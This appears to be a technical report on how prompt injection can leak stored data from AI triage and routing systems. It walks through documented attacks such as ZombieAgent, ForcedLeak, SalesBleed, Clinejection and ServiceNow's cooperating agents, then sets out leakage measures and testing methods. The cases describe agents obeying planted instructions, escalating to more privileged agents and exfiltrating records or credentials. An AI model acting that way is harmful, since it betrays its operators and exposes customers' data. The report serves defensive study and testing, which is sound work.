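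The limits can also make a system look safer than it is. Geoffrey Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that the average number of bits leaked can be small even when an attacker has a substantial chance of guessing the whole secret. He proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess instead. An attacker can make one best guess for each sequence of labels, so with $k$ possible labels, $n$ submissions can multiply that chance by at most $k^n$.

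For the ten-digit number, that chance starts at one in 10 billion. Five labels from 16 queues could raise it to about 0.01%, and eight could raise it to 43%. The attacker needs at least nine labels to be certain of the number, but might already be able to guess it correctly if an operator stops them after eight submissions.

### How a complainant can learn the label

Complainants can sometimes infer the label from which team answers or how quickly it replies. Neither sign is fully reliable, because an employee may already have moved the complaint, and weekends and busy periods affect the wait. The ticket status can also reveal part of the decision before a reply arrives, for example when a case page changes from "received" to "with a specialist".

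If the model refuses a complaint and the software sends it to a person, a delay or an error message may reveal the refusal to the attacker. The refusal can confirm a guess about the secret, as with two of the models that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested.

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) reports experiments on response times, although with a different kind of attack. The models tested sorted texts into two classes and explained each choice. They tended to write longer explanations for one class than for the other, and longer explanations took more time because models write one token at a time. The attacker first sent 200 texts to learn the usual difference in response time, then used response times to infer the class of other texts.

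Over the internet, this attack identified GPT-4o's answer about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompts contained examples that exaggerated the difference in length. On Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, accuracy was 63 to 67% with examples of equal length, even though the attacker in that test knew the exact number of tokens.

This attacker observes other people's encrypted requests and wants to know how the model classified them. A complainant, by contrast, can time only their own submission and wants data the model already holds. The insurer's model also outputs only a label, so its answers all take roughly the same time. If it wrote out its reasoning before choosing a label, an injected instruction might make that reasoning longer for a yes than for a no. The complainant could measure this only if the form returned a result immediately, because a difference of a few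 seconds would be undetectable in a reply that arrives two days later.

Zhang and colleagues also suggested an attack closer to the complaints desk, but did not test it. If a system explains which of its hidden rules a text has broken, the sender might infer the number of broken rules from the length of the response.

### ZombieAgent and the alphabet of links

A fixed set of choices can leak text of any length if the model can choose repeatedly. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, demonstrated this on ChatGPT with an attack called ZombieAgent. OpenAI had responded to an earlier attack by preventing ChatGPT from changing web addresses, so the model could no longer add stolen data to the end of a link.

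Babo avoided this restriction by supplying all the links in advance, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent the user an email containing the links and the instructions.
2. The user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, and ChatGPT read the email.
3. ChatGPT found the private data and converted it to lower case.
4. It opened the links that spelled out the data, and the attacker's server recorded them. Numbered versions of each link kept the characters in order.

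Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

Each character is one of 37 possibilities (26 letters, 10 digits and a space), so it carries 5.2 bits, not much more than the 4 bits in the insurer's queue label. But ChatGPT could open many links after reading a single email, while the desk chooses only one queue for each complaint.

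A small change to the desk could remove much of this advantage. Some complaints concern several products, so the operator might let the model assign any number of queues to each one. There are 65,536 possible combinations of 16 queues, which would raise the limit from 4 bits per submission to 16. An attacker would then need at least three submissions to extract the ten-digit number, instead of at least nine.

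### Labels that have to look plausible

An attacker may not be able to use every label freely if someone checks that the answers make sense. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this restriction in *πCreds*. In their system, a language model reads a person's private purchase history and scores their product expertise. A review site could use the score to decide how much weight to give the person's reviews, without seeing the purchases.

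The researchers imagined a dishonest site that trains the model to hide a private fact in its score, which ran from 0 to 100. In one test, the score's last digit was supposed to be 5 for men and 0 for women. The score also had to stay within five points of the original model's score so it would look normal. For comparison, they trained another model that ignored the expertise question and returned only 0 or 1.

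| Hidden fact | Recovered when the model returned 0 or 1 | Recovered when the score had to be plausible |
|---|---|---|
| The person's gender | 97–100% | 55–65% |
| Whether they had bought a certain doll | 85–95% | 45–55% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the restriction removed most of the leak. The leak seems to have shrunk because the model had to give a believable score while also encoding the secret. The size of the output set does not explain the drop, since the unrestricted model had only two possible answers. The doll result is less clear, because the model may have had trouble noticing one purchase in a long list.

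A yes/no signal that is right 65% of the time carries about 0.07 bits per submission if both kinds of error are equally common, so extracting a ten-digit number would take around 500 submissions.

Breckenridge and colleagues caution that a better attack might leak more, and that leaks add up when a system uses the same private data repeatedly. They also expect that adding a written explanation to the score would make hidden messages much easier to send. The same would apply to an insurer that showed complainants the model's reason for choosing a queue.

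Their attacker could retrain the model, which a complainant cannot do. But a complainant does not necessarily need plausible labels, since they may not care what happens to a fake complaint. Staff would limit the usable labels by moving misrouted cases before anyone replies. If the attacker described a burst pipe that had also damaged a car, perhaps three queues would seem reasonable. If staff corrected any choice outside those three, each submission would reveal at most 1.6 bits, and extracting the ten-digit number would take at least 21 submissions. This protection would disappear if the case page showed the model's choice before staff corrected it.

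### Untested in practice

No published experiment appears to have tested whether prompt injection can extract stored data from a classifier when the attacker sees only the label. The case for this attack rests on theory and on analogies with systems such as ChatGPT and πCreds.

Balashov and colleagues ran the closest test, a simulation of a company's internal assistant. They describe an attacker who asks yes/no questions about a secret, such as whether the first digit of a code is 5 or higher. If the assistant refuses to answer directly, the attacker can ask it to tell a joke for yes and give a weather report for no. This is similar to using queue names as a code, because either reply looks harmless and the attacker learns the answer from which one comes back.

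The paper reports that about $n$ such questions were enough to recover an $n$-bit secret more than 99% of the time. However, the attacker was a user of the assistant who could read every reply and rephrase a question after a refusal, and the paper gives few details of the test.

The result also requires very accurate answers. To recover a 34-bit secret in 99% of attempts while asking each question once, the attacker would need each answer to be right about 99.97% of the time. At 95% accuracy per answer, the attacker would recover the whole secret only 17% of the time. Asking each question several times would correct many of the errors, but at a complaints desk the attacker would have to submit another complaint for each repetition.

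## Documented attacks on triage and routing products

The best-documented attacks on commercial triage and routing products all targeted agents that could open records, run commands or send messages. Researchers carried out most of them as demonstrations. The exception was the attack on the programming assistant Cline, in which someone used a stolen credential to send unwanted software to users.

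### A copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent

In October 2024 Microsoft published a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents without programming. Customers email requests to a shared inbox. The agent looks up each customer's earlier dealings with the firm, picks the most suitable consultant and emails them the request with the relevant background. It works much like the agent version of the insurer's desk, but chooses a person instead of a queue.

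The security company Zenity attacked a simplified copy it had built. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, the copy had a file listing the representative for each account, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. Anyone who knew the inbox's address could write to it, and every new email started the agent.

The researchers first used the inbox to find out how the agent worked. One email made it reply with the names of its files. A second, almost identical email made it list its tools, including a search tool that Copilot Studio uses internally. These two emails gave a probing attacker much of what an informed attacker would know.

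The second part of Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes how the researchers used those names to extract data, with no action by an employee at any stage. They asked the agent for the file of account representatives, and it emailed them all of it, about ten rows. Zenity estimates that the same method could return about 100 rows at a time. In another email, they told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send them back. The agent returned dozens of full records, as many as fitted in one email.

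All the data left through the mail tool, which could send messages to any address. The agent only needed to write to the company's own representatives, so limiting the tool to staff addresses would have blocked all four replies, even though the injections had worked.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft classed it as critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest that it was mainly a filter for hostile prompts. The original emails stopped working. Zenity expects that other wordings would get past the filter but does not describe a successful attempt.

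Zenity also advises operators to specify exactly which addresses can start an agent, which is possible for an internal mailbox but not for a public complaints desk.

Zenity attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent, so there were no real victims. The test doesn't show whether McKinsey's agent was equally exposed, because the researchers based their copy on a promotional video, which might not have shown every restriction, such as a limit on who could receive the agent's emails. Microsoft's response is better evidence of a weakness in Copilot Studio than of one at McKinsey.

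### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce customers can put a form on their public website for people interested in their products, and a feature called Web-to-Lead saves each submission in the customer database as a "lead", meaning a potential customer. Anyone can submit the form without an account. Its description field has plenty of room for an attack because it holds up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025).

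Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, found that text in this field could take control of Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes an attack with five steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field.
2. An employee asks Agentforce an ordinary question about the new lead.
3. Agentforce reads the record and follows the attacker's instructions along with the employee's request.
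4. It searches the database for information about leads.
5. It sends the results to the attacker's website by way of an image.

The attacker cannot choose when the employee asks the question, but someone will probably ask it eventually, because companies collect leads to follow them up.

Willison's *ForcedLeak* reproduces a version of the attack in which the attacker wanted the leads' email addresses. Salesforce already defended against this kind of leak by allowing its pages to load content only from a list of trusted websites. However, one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. The new owner could then receive data at an address that Salesforce still trusted.

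Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and, by 8 September, had begun to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output, as Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports. Salesforce did not claim to have stopped the injection itself, and its alert to customers described the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection".

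The accounts of ForcedLeak describe what an attacker could have done, and none identifies a company that lost data. Customers were advised to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions, which is the only way to find an attempted attack that an employee's question has not yet triggered.

### SalesBleed and the control that followed

A year later, Zenity found a way around the new control. Salesforce's software checks an agent's answer before showing it to an employee and replaces any web address not on the trusted list with a placeholder, as PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains. An image on an attacker's website should therefore never load.

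On 24 September 2026, Zenity published an attack it called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack used the same public form as ForcedLeak. The injected text made the agent look up company names and deal values. The data then left through domain name lookups, which bypassed the check on web addresses. The researchers requested only a few fields, but the agent's search tool would typically also have had access to accounts and contacts.

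Zenity describes SalesBleed as a "zero-click" attack. Nobody had to click a link or approve anything, but an employee did have to trigger it with an ordinary query, as with ForcedLeak. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, specifies that the instruction stayed in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process the record. If a company set its agent to process every new lead automatically, the attack would not have to wait for an employee.

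Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026. Poireault dates the complete fix to 18 August, though published dates differ by a day. The fix repaired the check that removes untrusted addresses. As with ForcedLeak, there are no known victims.

Capsule Security found flaws in both Agentforce and Copilot Studio that leaked data through public forms, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Salesforce and Microsoft patched the flaws. The OECD's entry states that they "were exploited in practice", but its AI-generated summary describes only a discovery by researchers, so the entry is weak evidence of real thefts.

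Salesforce's repairs made each known attack harder, but they focused on the last step, in which the data is sent out. Blocking that step requires the company to anticipate every channel through which data could leave, and Salesforce missed an expired domain in 2025 and name lookups in 2026. Limiting the agent's search tool to the lead in question would have helped in both cases, because the agent would have found no other customers' data to send.

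### Cline's issue-triage bot

Cline is an open-source programming assistant that had passed 5 million installations by early 2026. Users report problems by opening public posts, called issues, in its GitHub repository. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a bot to triage these issues. For each new issue, the bot started Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which could investigate the problem and write a first response.

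Anyone with a free GitHub account could open an issue in Cline's project without special rights. Every new issue started the bot automatically. The software also inserted the issue's title directly into the operator's instructions, so a stranger's text appeared in what was supposed to be the most trusted part of the model's context.

The bot could run commands, edit files and browse the web. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing it on a copy of the project. He wrote a title that got the bot to install a software package of his choice. The installation ran code from that package before the model could inspect it. This worked in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made.

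The developers had restricted the bot's access to GitHub, and the only secret it could read directly was the key for using Claude. A separate nightly job held the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. But the bot and the nightly job shared a *cache*, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that jobs don't have to download them repeatedly. An attacker who could run code through the bot could replace files in the cache. The nightly job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which could send out the credentials. These were meant for publishing test versions, but they could also publish ordinary ones.

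Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. He followed up three times without getting a substantive answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot the same day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and replaced its credentials.

On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had obtained credentials for Cline that still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all of them, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. By then it had reached roughly 4,000 systems, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*.

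The Next Web reports that the attackers got in through a hostile issue title. Khan considers the triage bot the most obvious route but could not confirm that the intruder had used it. He found unusual failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, which looked like the result of someone tampering with the cache, perhaps with a tool Khan had published.

The harm is much better documented than its cause. Cline confirmed that someone used an exposed credential to publish the unauthorised version. They probably got the credential through prompt injection, since the weakness existed at the time and Khan's test of the first step worked. But no published record shows the GitHub issue that would have started the attack.

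### The Claude Code action

Cline's bot used Claude Code GitHub Actions, an Anthropic component that lets developers run Claude Code in a project's automated jobs. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, June 2026) reports flaws that affected other projects using this component, including Anthropic's own.

By default, the component was supposed to respond only to people who had permission to change a project's code, but its check also accepted any account that GitHub labelled as a bot. Anyone can register a bot account and use it to open an issue on a public project, so strangers could pass the check.

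RyotaK used Anthropic's own issue-triage bot as an example. Opening an issue started the bot, which read text that resembled an error message. Claude tried to recover from the supposed error by running commands in the text, which gave it access to secrets in the running program's settings. It then wrote the secrets into the public issue, where an attacker could read them and use them to obtain permission to change the project's code. Anthropic ran a similar job in the component's own project, so a malicious change there could have spread to every project that used the component.

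Attackers could exploit a second weakness without a bot account. Anthropic's example triage job, which it offered for others to copy, contained the same setting that had opened Cline's bot to every GitHub user. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and suitable only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues.

RyotaK argues that even a labelling job is unsafe under this setting. The permission it needs to label issues also lets it edit or delete them. It must also hold a key for using Claude, and at the time it posted a summary of its work on a public page, where secrets could leak. An attacker who obtained the job's access token could edit a trusted user's issue just before a more powerful Claude job read it. The second job would then follow the attacker's instructions as if the trusted user had written them.

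This is relevant to any operator who describes a system as "only a classifier". Anthropic's triage bot was meant to label, but it also had tools and credentials. The same injection could not be used to read credentials or run commands at the insurer's label-only desk, because the model there has no access to either.

RyotaK reported the bot-account flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic fixed the other problems in several rounds between February and April. It turned off the public summaries by default, restricted a command that could send data to outside addresses, and made the component ignore issues edited after the job started. It also began removing secrets from the settings passed to programs that Claude starts. RyotaK received $4,800 in rewards.

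These repairs did not cover a related flaw that Microsoft's researchers found in Claude Code's file-reading tool. That flaw could also expose secrets from the program's settings, and Anthropic fixed it separately in May. Developers therefore had to update two programs, as trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* points out.

RyotaK says that attackers had exploited variants of the unsafe setting before he published, but names only Cline as an example. He reports no real attack that used the bot-account flaw. The Next Web describes a failed attack from late February, when an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw planted instructions in a configuration file for a Claude-based code reviewer. Claude recognised the attempt and refused to follow them. Published demonstrations tend to leave out failures like this, so they can make the models seem easier to manipulate than they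 are.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work when one cannot complete a task alone. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, showed in 2025 that an attacker could exploit this through the text of a ticket.

In this demonstration, Costello acted as an internal user with a basic account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He put an instruction in a ticket's description, and it took effect only when an administrator asked an agent to deal with that ticket.

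The administrator's agent could read and summarise tickets. The attacker's instruction was to copy text from a confidential ticket and to look for help if the agent could not do so. The agent passed the work to another agent that could change records. ServiceNow's agents normally have the rights of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator, so the second agent could open the confidential ticket. It copied the contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

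In other tests, Costello got agents to send records outside the company by email and to give administrator rights to an attacker's account. AppOmni reports no real victims.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended. It clarified its documentation but, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, did not plan to change the product. Costello largely agreed about the facts, saying in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI" and attributing the behaviour to default settings.

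ServiceNow and Costello disagree about how much the customer should have to do. Companies can prevent the attack by requiring a person to approve powerful actions, or by separating agents that read tickets from agents that change them. This supports ServiceNow's view that the product can be used safely. But agents deployed to the same assistant join one team by default and can find each other automatically, and Costello says that users often don't realise this. The defaults therefore seem hard to defend, because a company cannot sensibly accept a risk it doesn't know about.

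If a company turned incoming emails into tickets, an outsider could plant the same instruction by email but could not log in afterwards to read the copied text. The outsider would need another way to get it, such as an agent that sends email or a public page that shows the ticket's description.

### The six cases compared

In the table, "none known" means that the published accounts identify no victim of that particular flaw.

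| Case | What the attacker needed | What started the agent | What could leave, and how | Response | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of McKinsey's agent | The inbox's address | Each new email | Staff list and customer records, by email | Probably a filter | None, because it was a copy |
| ForcedLeak | A public web form | An employee's query | Leads' email addresses, through an image | Domain recovered, trusted addresses enforced | None known |
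| SalesBleed | A public web form | An employee's query | Company names and deal values, through name lookups | Check on addresses repaired | None known |
| Cline | A free GitHub account | Each new issue | Publishing credentials, through altered files in a shared cache | Bot removed, credentials replaced | About 4,000 systems, but the way in is unconfirmed |
| Claude Code action | A registered GitHub bot | Each new issue | Access credentials, written into the public issue | Bots blocked by default, other routes closed | None known |
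| ServiceNow | A basic account | An administrator's request | A confidential ticket, copied into the attacker's own | Clearer documentation | None known |

The companies' responses are good evidence that these weaknesses existed. Microsoft and Anthropic paid researchers for their reports, Salesforce changed its product twice, and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour but denied that it was a fault. Cline removed its bot and called its own slow response "unacceptable".

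Most of the researchers worked for companies that sell security products or services. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security product when it announced ForcedLeak, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. AppOmni launched a product for detecting malicious prompts on the day it published the ServiceNow research. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and RyotaK's employer, GMO Flatt Security, offers security testing. Khan's post does not advertise a product, although he wrote the tool that the intruder at Cline may have used.

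These interests don't make the technical findings false, and the vendors confirmed most of them. But the interests probably affect which findings become public. A security company has good reason to publish an attack that extracts a customer database but little reason to publish 50 failed attempts. None of the reports gives a success rate with a stated number of attempts, so the insurer can't use them to estimate how often a hostile complaint would work.

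One reason so few victims are known may be that these thefts are hard to notice. In the Salesforce attacks, the stolen data left in requests that few employees would ever see, and the only lasting trace in the database might be an odd description in one lead among thousands. The attack on Cline became visible because the intruder published software under the company's name. Someone who only copied customer records would have had no reason to do anything so conspicuous.

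## How confidentiality is defined and measured

An insurer that wants to test its own desk first has to decide what would count as a leak. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, divided this work into four steps: finding out what a system's users need to protect, writing it down as a formal requirement, building a model of the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement.

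Nobody can yet complete the last step for a large language model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. Operators have to rely on tests instead, and the value of a test depends on the quality of the requirement it checks.

### A goal that a test can check

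A testable confidentiality goal specifies the data, the attacker, the channels and how much leakage the operator will accept. "Customer data must stay confidential" is too vague to test. The insurer's goal might be that an outside submitter who knows the system's design and sends up to 20 complaints has less than a 1% chance of learning another customer's name, policy number or bank details from replies, the case page or outgoing network requests.

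Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind were similarly specific when they tested Gemini models. The data was a passport number, social security number or password reset token from earlier in a conversation. The attacker could send the user an email or calendar invitation, but had not seen the conversation or the secret. The channel was a tool that sent email or edited the shared calendar event.

In the email version, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model called the tool with the attacker's address and the secret in the message. They did not count calls that the model only wrote out as text, because nothing had been sent. They would not have counted a secret leaked through an image link either, so a low score on this test would be weak evidence that other channels are secure.

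### Non-interference

The strictest goal is *non-interference*, which means that what the submitter observes does not depend on the protected data at all. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in terms of users and commands. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. In simplified notation, group $G$ does not interfere with user $u$ if

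$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(p_G(w))$$

for every possible history of commands $w$. Here $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ is what $u$ sees after that history, and $p_G(w)$ is the same history with all of $G$'s commands removed.

At the insurer, $u$ could be the woman with the burst pipe and $G$ everyone else who has ever complained. To check the condition, one would delete $G$'s complaints from the desk's history and rerun the desk on what remains. If she ever saw anything different, the other customers would be interfering with her, and she might be able to learn something about them.

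For testing, it is easier to keep the submission the same and change the stored data. Non-interference then requires that

$$P(O = o \mid x, d) = P(O = o \mid x, d')$$

for every submission $x$, every two versions $d$ and $d'$ of the protected data, and every outcome $o$. $O$ is everything the submitter observes. The probabilities are necessary because a language model may respond differently to the same input, whereas the 1982 definition assumes a machine that always responds in the same way.

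This suggests a paired test. The insurer could send the same hostile complaint 100 times with one phone number in the context and 100 times with another, then compare the queues. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, the desk is leaking information about the number, even if no digit of either number appears in a reply. The test can find a violation but cannot rule one out, because someone could always write a complaint that the insurer has not tried.

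An operator can still achieve non-interference by keeping the protected data out of the context and ensuring that no tool can fetch it. Changing the data then cannot affect what the model does.

Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that their approach does not cover what people infer from information they are allowed to have. For example, if the insurer published the number of complaints from each building, neighbours might work out who had complained. The approach also leaves out anything users learn outside the system, such as from a friend who works for the insurer.

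### Why useful systems allow some leakage

Taken literally, non-interference would prohibit much of what a complaints desk normally does. When the desk is busy, other people's complaints make each customer wait longer, and she can observe the delay. Operators also include past complaints as examples because they influence the model's choice of queue. If a customer learns which queue her complaint went to, those past complaints have affected what she sees.

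Rushby (1992) discusses a similar difficulty with encryption devices in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. Such a device encrypts the body of each message but must leave the header readable, because the network needs it to deliver the message. A rule against any flow of information from the private side to the public side would make the device useless. A workable rule requires all information that crosses to pass through either the encryption unit or the bypass for headers.

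The insurer could adopt a rule of this kind that lets stored data affect what a complainant sees only through the queue name in a fixed reply. Engineers could check much of the system's compliance by reading the ordinary software around the model. But the rule does not limit how much information the queue name carries, and Rushby treats the behaviour of the permitted components as a separate problem.

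Useful systems therefore usually allow a bounded leak, with an agreed limit on how much data may escape or how often. The limit can be a number of bits per label or a maximum leak rate. It makes sense to set it per attacker instead of per message, since an attacker who gets too little from one message can send more.

### How confidentiality differs from accuracy

Accuracy is an average over typical messages. If the desk is 95% accurate, 5% of ordinary complaints go to the wrong queue, and staff can usually move them to the right one.

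Confidentiality depends on messages that an attacker chooses. A weakness that affected one in a million ordinary complaints would have no visible effect on accuracy, but an attacker who found it could use it every time. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a battery, whose safety depends on how often it fails in normal use and whose security depends on how easily someone can make it fail remotely.

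A disclosure is also permanent. The insurer can help a customer change an exposed bank account number, but it cannot make her medical history private again. In some other intake systems, a classification error can also cause permanent harm. If software gives an emergency call too low a priority, the patient may die before anyone corrects the mistake.

### Measures and their blind spots

Researchers use several measures of leakage, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

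| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | Share of attack attempts in which protected data reaches the attacker | How much data leaked each time |
| Exact recovery | Share of attempts that reveal the complete secret | Nine correct digits of a ten-digit number |
| Partial recovery | Share of the secret that the attacker obtains | Whether that part is of any use |
| Records exposed | Number of different people or files whose data leaked | How sensitive each one is |
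| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal | Whether the goal involved data |
| Refusal rate | Share of messages that the model declines to process | Whether the refusal prevented a leak or confirmed a guess |

Counting only exact recovery can make a system look much safer than it is. An attacker who recovers nine digits of a ten-digit number has only ten possibilities left, but the attempt counts as a failure. Counting partial recovery can exaggerate the problem, because random guessing would get about one digit in ten right. A tester should therefore subtract the score an attacker could get by guessing without the system from the partial-recovery score.

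Lan and colleagues defined two measures for secrets that their agent sent in pieces. One counts a run as a leak if any fragment appears in the first few requests, and the other counts only runs in which every fragment arrives. If only one of four fragments gets out, the run counts as a leak by the first measure but not the second, so both are worth reporting.

An attack success rate also depends on how researchers combine the results of different attack texts. Shi and colleagues used automated methods to write the texts, tested them on 500 conversations that each contained a different secret, and reported the success rate of the best text. This is more relevant than the average over all texts, because an attacker can discard the ones that fail. In every scenario, at least one method found a text that worked in over 70% of conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. Using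 the same 500 conversations to choose the best text and measure its success rate inflates the figure, but probably only slightly, since each method produced fewer than 20 texts.

The refusal rate matters because a desk that refused every complaint would have a leak rate of zero but be useless. The insurer should report refusals of honest complaints separately from refusals of hostile ones.

### Canary tests

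Canaries make it possible to detect leaks automatically. The insurer could invent one customer for its past complaints, another for its retrieved documents and a third for its customer database, each with a policy number that no real customer has. If one of these numbers turned up outside the company, the insurer would know which store had leaked.

Using many canaries is safer than using one. Shi and colleagues gave each test conversation its own realistic secret, so a text that worked for only one value would score badly. The insurer should also run the test with harmless complaints. When Lan and colleagues did this, the agent never contacted their server, so they could attribute the requests in the other runs to the attack.

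The insurer should count leaks at the point where data leaves its control. Searching only the replies would have missed 95% of the successful attacks in that study. Counting canaries in messages between agents would overcount leaks, since much of that data never leaves the system. The places to check include a test complainant's mailbox, the case page as a complainant sees it, and a web server that the testers control.

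Recording blocked attempts also helps show whether a defence worked. Lan and colleagues tested several defences in 30 runs each. When they allowed requests only to listed domains, the agent tried to contact the researchers' server in every run, and the software blocked it each time. When they used a filter for random-looking text, the agent never tried to contact the server. Both defences had a leak rate of zero, but the filter never had to block anything, so the test does not show whether it would have worked.

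A simple text search will miss a canary that the model has encoded, translated, split into pieces or spelled out through queue names. To catch these cases, the person playing the attacker can try to reconstruct the canary at the end of the test, using only what a complainant would have seen. If the canary is too long to guess, a correct answer counts as a leak however the data got out.

### What a clean test proves

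Suppose the insurer makes 300 independent attack attempts and finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero. A system with a 1% leak rate would pass this test about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), and one with a higher rate would pass less often, so the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%. For $n$ clean trials, the bound is roughly $3/n$. A single leak would raise the bound for 300 trials to about 1.6%.

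The same reasoning gives the probability of at least one leak over repeated attempts:

$$P(\text{at least one leak in } n \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the leak rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows which leak rates can be ruled out after different numbers of trials without a leak.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Chance of a leak in 20 attempts at that rate |
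|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The first row applies to the defences that Lan and colleagues tested. The small number of runs matters less for the list of permitted domains, because ordinary code blocks the addresses and treats the same address the same way each time. The greater uncertainty is whether an attacker could send the data through a domain on the list, for example by taking over a legitimate website.

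### Choosing between two systems

Suppose the insurer can choose between two systems. System A is 95% accurate and has a leak rate of 2%, while system B is 92% accurate and has a leak rate of 0.1%. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% for A and 2% for B.

A single combined score could hide this difference. If the insurer averaged each system's accuracy with the share of attacks it resisted, A would score 96.5 and B just under 96, so A would appear slightly better.

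Comparing the expected numbers of errors and leaks is more informative. If the desk receives 10,000 honest complaints and 20 attacks in a year, A will misroute about 500 complaints and B about 800, with an expected 0.4 leaks for A and 0.02 for B. Choosing B therefore means accepting about 300 more misrouted complaints to avoid an expected 0.38 leaks, which makes sense if the insurer considers one leak worse than about 790 misrouted complaints.

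That figure depends on the number of attacks. With 200 attacks a year, B would be the better choice if a leak were worse than about 79 misrouted complaints. With two attacks a year, the figure would be about 7,900. Few operators know how many attacks they receive. The size of each leak also matters, since one successful attack might expose one policy number or a hundred complete records.

The insurer would also need much more testing to verify B's leak rate than its accuracy. About 1,000 labelled complaints would usually distinguish 95% accuracy from 92%. Showing that a leak rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak, and a system with a rate of exactly 0.1% would leak at least once in that many trials 95% of the time.

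### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. But an adaptive attacker learns from failures, which can raise the chance of success with each attempt. After one success, the attacker can reuse the successful text to extract more records. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to the attack.

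Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate the risk. In the results for Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues cite, the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. If further attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. One likely reason is that some tasks were much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on them kept failing.

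A test in which every attack fails is also less informative when its trials are similar. For example, the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts in the same scenario always had the same outcome, the test would in effect have only 72 trials, and the upper bound on the attack success rate would rise from about 0.4% to about 4%.

The insurer could avoid some of these problems by testing whole campaigns. In each campaign, an adaptive attacker would submit 20 complaints and see only what a real complainant sees. The insurer would then count the campaigns that produced a leak. It would need about 300 separate campaigns (6,000 complaints) without a leak to show that the chance per campaign was below 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers no more skilled than the one in the test.

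### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems it classifies as high-risk to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks". High accuracy alone would therefore not satisfy the article. The article sets no maximum leak rate or minimum number of trials, so providers have to decide what is appropriate and justify their decision.

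Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or decide which calls get help first. Some intake systems are therefore clearly covered, but the insurer's complaints desk probably is not. A provider can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment.

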